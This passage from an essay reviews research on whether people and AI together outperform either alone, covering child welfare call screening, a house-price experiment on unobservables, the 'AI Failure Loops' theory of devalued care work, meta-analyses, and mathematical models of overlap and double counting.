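| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.84 | 0 |

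In the last row the weights differ by 0.4 on every case, so the within measure is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. The across measure is 0 because the human weight never changes; the 0.84 printed for it in the paper is a misprint. The measures describe how the two sides share the work but do not show whether the result is good, so a researcher still has to compare the joint score with the two solo scores.

Rastogi and colleagues ran a simulation to see when each kind of combination is useful. Ten features determined an outcome, and two linear models represented the person and the machine. The researchers varied how many features the models shared and calculated the best possible weights for each case. With no shared features, the best policy relied more on blending, since each model had only part of the relevant information. As the number of shared features grew, the within measure fell and the across measure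 rose, so routing became more useful. When the models shared all ten features, combining them offered no benefit.

In a second simulation, the two sides had the same features but different objectives, and routing worked better than blending. Call screening involves both kinds of difference, so the simulations do not establish a single best design for it. They also give only an upper limit, since a real screener does not know the best weights.

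### Reminding people what the model cannot see

The Allegheny workers often did not know which facts the tool had already counted. Unobservables are facts that affect the outcome but are not available to the model. The decision-maker can see some of them, as when a caller describes a child's injuries. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2023), Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether pointing out unobservables would help.

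The researchers recruited 664 people online and asked them to predict the sale prices of 24 houses. Participants learned the true price after each of the first 12 guesses and got no feedback on the rest. Everyone saw eight facts about each house and a price predicted by a model. The researchers had removed three of those facts from the model's data: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. This cut the model's accuracy from about 81% to 70%.

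One group got no reminder of what the model was missing, a second got one at the start, and a third got one at the start and again with every house. With the repeated reminders, experienced house browsers, who had tended to rely on their own reading of the facts, drew more on a combination of the model's price and the missing facts. Less experienced participants also changed, giving more weight to the rating of materials and finish.

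Neither kind of reminder made people significantly more accurate overall. A single reminder at the start made the less experienced participants slightly less accurate, perhaps because it lowered their trust in the model without showing them how to correct it. People in all three groups had already learned to use the two most helpful missing facts, which was fairly easy because they had eight facts to scan and got immediate feedback on 12 houses.

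Participants' predictions were on average about $17,800 closer to the true price than the model's. However, the experiment had no group that worked without the model, so we cannot tell whether seeing its price helped participants or whether they would have done as well or better with the eight facts alone. The comparison also favors the participants, because the researchers had weakened the model by removing the three facts that individually best predicted price.

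The experiment's results may not apply well to a hotline. Participants read the missing facts in a table, whereas a screener has to pick them out of a conversation. Screeners also have hundreds of variables to consider and may never learn whether a decision was right. Holstein and colleagues suggest that reminders could be more useful under those conditions, but they warn of double counting. For example, a screener who hears about a parent's drug use might raise the risk estimate when the tool has already raised it because of that parent's treatment records.

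## The critique of automation-first design and the wider evidence, 2023 to 2026

The classroom and child welfare studies each looked at one tool in one line of work, but Holstein has also made a more general claim about how organisations choose AI for skilled workers. In a 2023 interview with the magazine *Ubiquity*, Holstein spoke about how little credit human expertise gets. In the MIT talk, Holstein goes further and argues that today's AI systems for workers are often "missed opportunities" to complement what those workers can do.

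Calling a tool a missed opportunity implies that a better one was possible. The claim still needs an explanation of why organisations would keep missing that opportunity, and evidence on whether better tools would make people and AI together outperform either alone.

### How undervalued work gets poor tools

In *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (*Big Data & Society*, 2026), Kawakami and colleagues argue that an occupation's low status leads to bad AI, which then lowers the occupation's status further. They call this cycle an AI Failure Loop. Their argument concerns three US occupations in which most workers are women: home care (85%), social work (85%) and school teaching (77%). Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues presented an earlier version in *AI Failure Loops in Feminized Labor* (2024).

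The cycle starts with managers, policymakers and developers who see little of the work and undervalue it. The skills involved look simple to them, and therefore easy to automate. Developers then build and test a tool based on that view, so it leaves out much of what workers do. When the tool disappoints, developers and managers blame the workers. The workers' reputation for skill falls, and developers design the next tool with a lower estimate of what workers know.

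Kawakami and colleagues divide this cycle into six failure modes, each of which makes the others more likely.

| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise Misunderstanding | People with more power misjudge what workers know | Health executives and officials regard home health aides as unskilled companions |
| Managerial Over Worker Needs | The tool serves the organisation's targets at workers' expense | Software matches aides to shifts, and aides worry that it ignores personality and compassion |
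| Design Exclusion | Workers have little or no say in the design | A 2022 survey found only nine studies of technology to support aides, and in seven of them aides were just one of several groups of users |
| Inappropriate Evaluation | Tests favour the AI or overlook the workers' part | Studies of classroom AI measure students' results and ignore the work of running the software |
| Forced Use | Workers cannot refuse the tool | Companies sell software to school districts, and teachers may have little say |
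| Unwarranted Blame | Workers answer for the tool's faults | Commentators call teachers too old or too uninterested to use technology |

Home health aides show how the cycle can waste a complementary strength. They wash, feed and watch over elderly and disabled people in private homes, where doctors and policymakers never see them at work. One nurse told a researcher that aides notice changes in a client, but that nobody takes them seriously. A tool that helped aides record and report these changes would use information that medical records lack. Governments have instead invested heavily in care robots. A review of 27 papers on these robots found mixed results at best, and the robots often added to carers' workload because somebody had to operate and maintain them.

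Developers also built early tools for medical decisions without consulting doctors, and hospitals and academics spent millions of dollars before finding that doctors ignored the results. Because doctors could ignore a tool, anyone who wanted them to use one had to find out what was wrong with it, and researchers began to study what doctors needed. Allegheny's call screeners, by contrast, feared for their jobs if they disagreed with their tool too often. Teachers are somewhere in between, since some have managed to abandon an AI tutor, but districts and developers may blame the teachers and change nothing.

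The comparison with doctors makes the theory narrower and more precise. Most AI tools for doctors failed, so a tool can fail even when its users have high status. Status might instead explain whether anyone fixes the tool afterwards. Researchers could test this by following successive versions of tools in occupations with more and less power to refuse them, but nobody in this group has done so yet.

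The paper is a focused review of published research and reports on the three occupations, which the team chose because its members had already worked with people in them. The team noticed common trends, then searched for more literature on them. This is a reasonable way to identify a pattern, but it can't show how common the pattern is or how many tools in the same occupations worked well.

Kawakami and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that organisations could begin to reverse the cycle by giving workers a central part in design, evaluation and governance. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) describes a small example of this in social work. In workshops at an organisation whose social workers already use large language models, 19 of the social workers wrote 16 test cases for judging the models' help. In one use, a model suggests questions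 to help a social worker reflect on a case.

One of the paper's recommendations conflicts with the rest of Holstein's programme. Because Allegheny compared workers with its tool on a flawed target, Kawakami and colleagues question whether workers should be measured against AI at all, and suggest alternatives such as measuring worker satisfaction. Satisfaction is worth measuring, but complementarity is by definition a comparison of scores, so nobody can claim it without them. A better response to a flawed target is to find a better target, as the Colorado trial did by using hospital records.

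### What the experiments show

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) provide the broadest test. Their 2024 meta-analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. In October 2026 they released a second one, restricted to generative AI, that shares almost no studies with the first.

Both report results as Hedges' g, which puts different measures on a common scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores vary), with a slight correction for small samples. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

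| Comparison | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On that 10-point scale, people in the newer results gained about 5 points from the AI but still scored 3.5 points below whichever of the two was better alone. This pattern of augmentation without complementarity persisted after generative AI arrived.

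The first row of the newer results is based on 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The second is based on only 171, from 54 experiments, because few researchers test the AI alone. Removing eight outlying experiments shrinks the shortfall to −0.20. When the two measured scores are close, luck helps decide which is higher, so using the better one for comparison sets the standard slightly too high. This probably explains only a small part of the shortfall. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage.

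These averages support Holstein's claim that most current systems fail to achieve complementarity, but they are weaker evidence on whether better design could achieve it. Results varied greatly between experiments, and about 94% of that variation reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Some combinations must therefore do much better than the average.

### Would better experiments change the result?

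Before either meta-analysis appeared, Rastogi, Holstein and colleagues had objected that many experiments use untrained crowdworkers or withhold the information that only the person would have.

The 2026 results partly support this objection. Crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did (p < 0.001), but Vaccaro and colleagues report that difference only for the comparison with people working alone. It suggests that professionals gain more from AI than crowdworkers do, but it does not show that professionals with AI outperform the AI alone. The factors that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss do not include whether people had information the AI lacked, so the second half of the objection remains untested.

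The finding on division of labour is more helpful to Holstein's case. Studies in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had better results than other studies on both comparisons, including the harder one against the better of the two alone (p = 0.031). This fits the view that designers should work out what people and AI are each good at before they build anything. The evidence is still weak, because the researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and studies that divided the labour may have differed in other ways too. Their results were also not necessarily positive, even if they were better than those of other studies.

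In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave questions on science, factual knowledge, long documents and deception to GPT-5-mini, a small language model, and to people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. The model alone got 68.9% right, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. A rule that chose between the two answers by confidence got 69.3% right, 0.4 points more than the model alone.

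People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have brought the score to about 78%. The rule could not identify those questions because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. In a second test, people saw the model's two likeliest answers to the questions it was least sure of. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%, mainly because they accepted its correct suggestions. They were not significantly better at catching its mistakes.

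The crowdworker objection applies here, since some of the questions were graduate-level science and experts would probably have caught more errors. But the model was also far weaker than the best systems of late 2026, and a stronger one would have made fewer errors.

The objection is weaker when the task suits ordinary people. Holstein and colleagues also used Prolific, along with social media, to recruit participants for their house-price experiment, but they deliberately avoided specialised tasks. People working with the model beat the model alone, though the model had been weakened.

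A 2026 paper in *PNAS Nexus* by Cleotilde Gonzalez and others tries to list what people and AI need to work together successfully. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration*, the conditions include who is on the team, how well people's trust matches the AI's reliability, training, and the structure of the task. The framework treats reasoning, memory and attention as work that people and AI can share. It has much in common with Holstein's approach, and Hoda Heidari worked on both this paper and the earlier taxonomy. Like the taxonomy, it is more useful for planning an experiment than for predicting the result.

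### Good enough to help, not good enough to replace

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use a mathematical model to study whether people will still have anything to add if AI keeps improving. A person and an AI each estimate the same unknown quantity from a common pool of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable each estimate is but treats the two as independent, and so counts the shared clues twice. A doctor does this by treating an AI's warning as a second reason for concern when the AI based it on the blood test the doctor has just read.

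Precision is the inverse of an estimate's variance, so higher is better. Write τ_H for the person's precision, τ_A for the AI's, and τ_0 for the precision of what everyone knew beforehand. The average squared errors are then:

- person alone: 1/(τ_0 + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ_0 + τ_A)
- person with AI: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

The last term is the cost of overlap. Complementarity occurs when the third error is smaller than both of the others. The AI has to be good enough to help the person but not yet good enough to do better without them. Setting τ_0 and τ_H to 1 gives these ranges:

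| Overlap | AI precision at which the person with AI does best |
|---|---|
| 10% | up to 5.7 |
| 25% | up to 2.6 |
| 50% | up to 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| 75% or more | none |

With 25% overlap, an AI more than twice as precise as the person can still do better with the person's help. With 60% overlap, a weak AI makes the person worse, and an AI only slightly more precise than the person performs better alone. As overlap increases, the range of AI precision in which the two do better together than either does alone shrinks from both ends until it disappears.

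In this model, replacing people becomes the best choice only because they double-count. Someone who combined the two sources perfectly would always add something. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend training people, improving interfaces and building AI to predict what people miss. The advice is sensible, but nobody has yet shown that it works well, and the first attempt, reminding people about unobservables in the house-price experiment, was disappointing.

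Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, count corrections. If the pair never changes an answer on which both agree, it beats the AI alone only if the person corrects the AI's errors more often than they overrule its right answers. In the invented example from the first section, where the AI alone scored 85, a person who corrected eight errors and overruled three right answers would raise the score to 90.

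A better AI leaves fewer errors to correct. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found a "dominance trap", in which a strong advantage for the AI can lead people to correct it less. The Bayesian model leaves this problem out because the person in it never stops paying attention. In the same case studies, complementarity could survive a tendency to defer to the AI, provided that the person and the AI made sufficiently different errors.

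### Does care work resist automation?

Holstein argues that teaching, social work and care will be hard to automate fully even as AI becomes more capable. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) similarly call the core tasks of educators and health workers "ill-suited for full automation, at least at present".

The Bayesian model gives some support to this view. Much of what an aide knows about a client, such as how they looked yesterday or whether they have stopped eating, is in no database, so overlap is low. The AI's precision is also limited because it can use only the clues it has, so it might never become good enough to replace the aide's judgment, however well it reasons. But both the overlap and the limit on precision depend on what data people collect. A camera in the client's home, or software that listens to calls to a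 child welfare hotline, would give the AI clues that only the worker has now. Whether clients and families would accept this may matter as much as how capable the AI is.

An aide's job could escape full automation even if the aide's judgment no longer counted for much. An aide lifts, washes and keeps company with a client. The model covers only estimates, so it doesn't apply to these tasks, but they are good reasons to expect the job to last. Software could still take over the decision about when to call a nurse, leaving the aide to do whatever the machine could not, as in Licklider's "semi-automatic" system.

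There is little direct evidence from late 2026. The clinical cases concern diagnosis and similar decisions, and the October meta-analysis pools many kinds of task, so neither provides much evidence about how an experienced aide or teacher compares with a current AI system. The premise seems sound for physical care and personal relationships, but doubtful for predictions that rely mostly on recorded data.

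This is also a problem for the theory of AI Failure Loops. Kawakami and colleagues expect advances in AI to make people overestimate it even more. That may happen, but some estimates that were too high in 2022 will have become accurate since. Anyone who argues that a tool fails because its makers overrate AI needs to recheck that claim with each generation of systems.

### Better performance and better jobs

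Even where complementarity holds, workers may not benefit. Acemoglu and colleagues define pro-worker AI as AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Their standard concerns the labour market and Holstein's concerns performance, so a tool can meet one without meeting the other. For example, a pulse oximeter lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen, which once required a blood draw, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse to read the result. The device makes the technician more valuable but may make some of the other workers involved less valuable. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a technology unambiguously good for workers only if it creates new tasks that require new expertise.

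They are also more optimistic about collaboration than the experiments warrant. They argue that a collaborator, unlike an automated system, does not have to be nearly flawless, because a doctor diagnoses better with a stethoscope than without one. That is true, but a stethoscope cannot diagnose anyone by itself. They never compare the human-AI pair with the AI alone, a comparison that most pairs fail.

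To explain the shortage of good tools, Kawakami and colleagues emphasise the low status of the workers, while Acemoglu and colleagues emphasise money and ideology. They argue that leading firms expect to earn more from replacing expertise than from extending it, and that the AI field's highest goal is to build machines that exceed all human abilities. Both explanations could be right, since an employer who underrates a skill will also overestimate the savings from automating it.

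Their remedies overlap in giving workers a say. The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), a summary of the economists' paper, lists nine policy directions, including taxing the hiring of workers and the purchase of software more equally, investing in AI for health care and education, and giving workers a formal say. Kawakami and colleagues would extend that say to whether and when an organisation stops using a tool, which would give aides and teachers some of the power that doctors already have.
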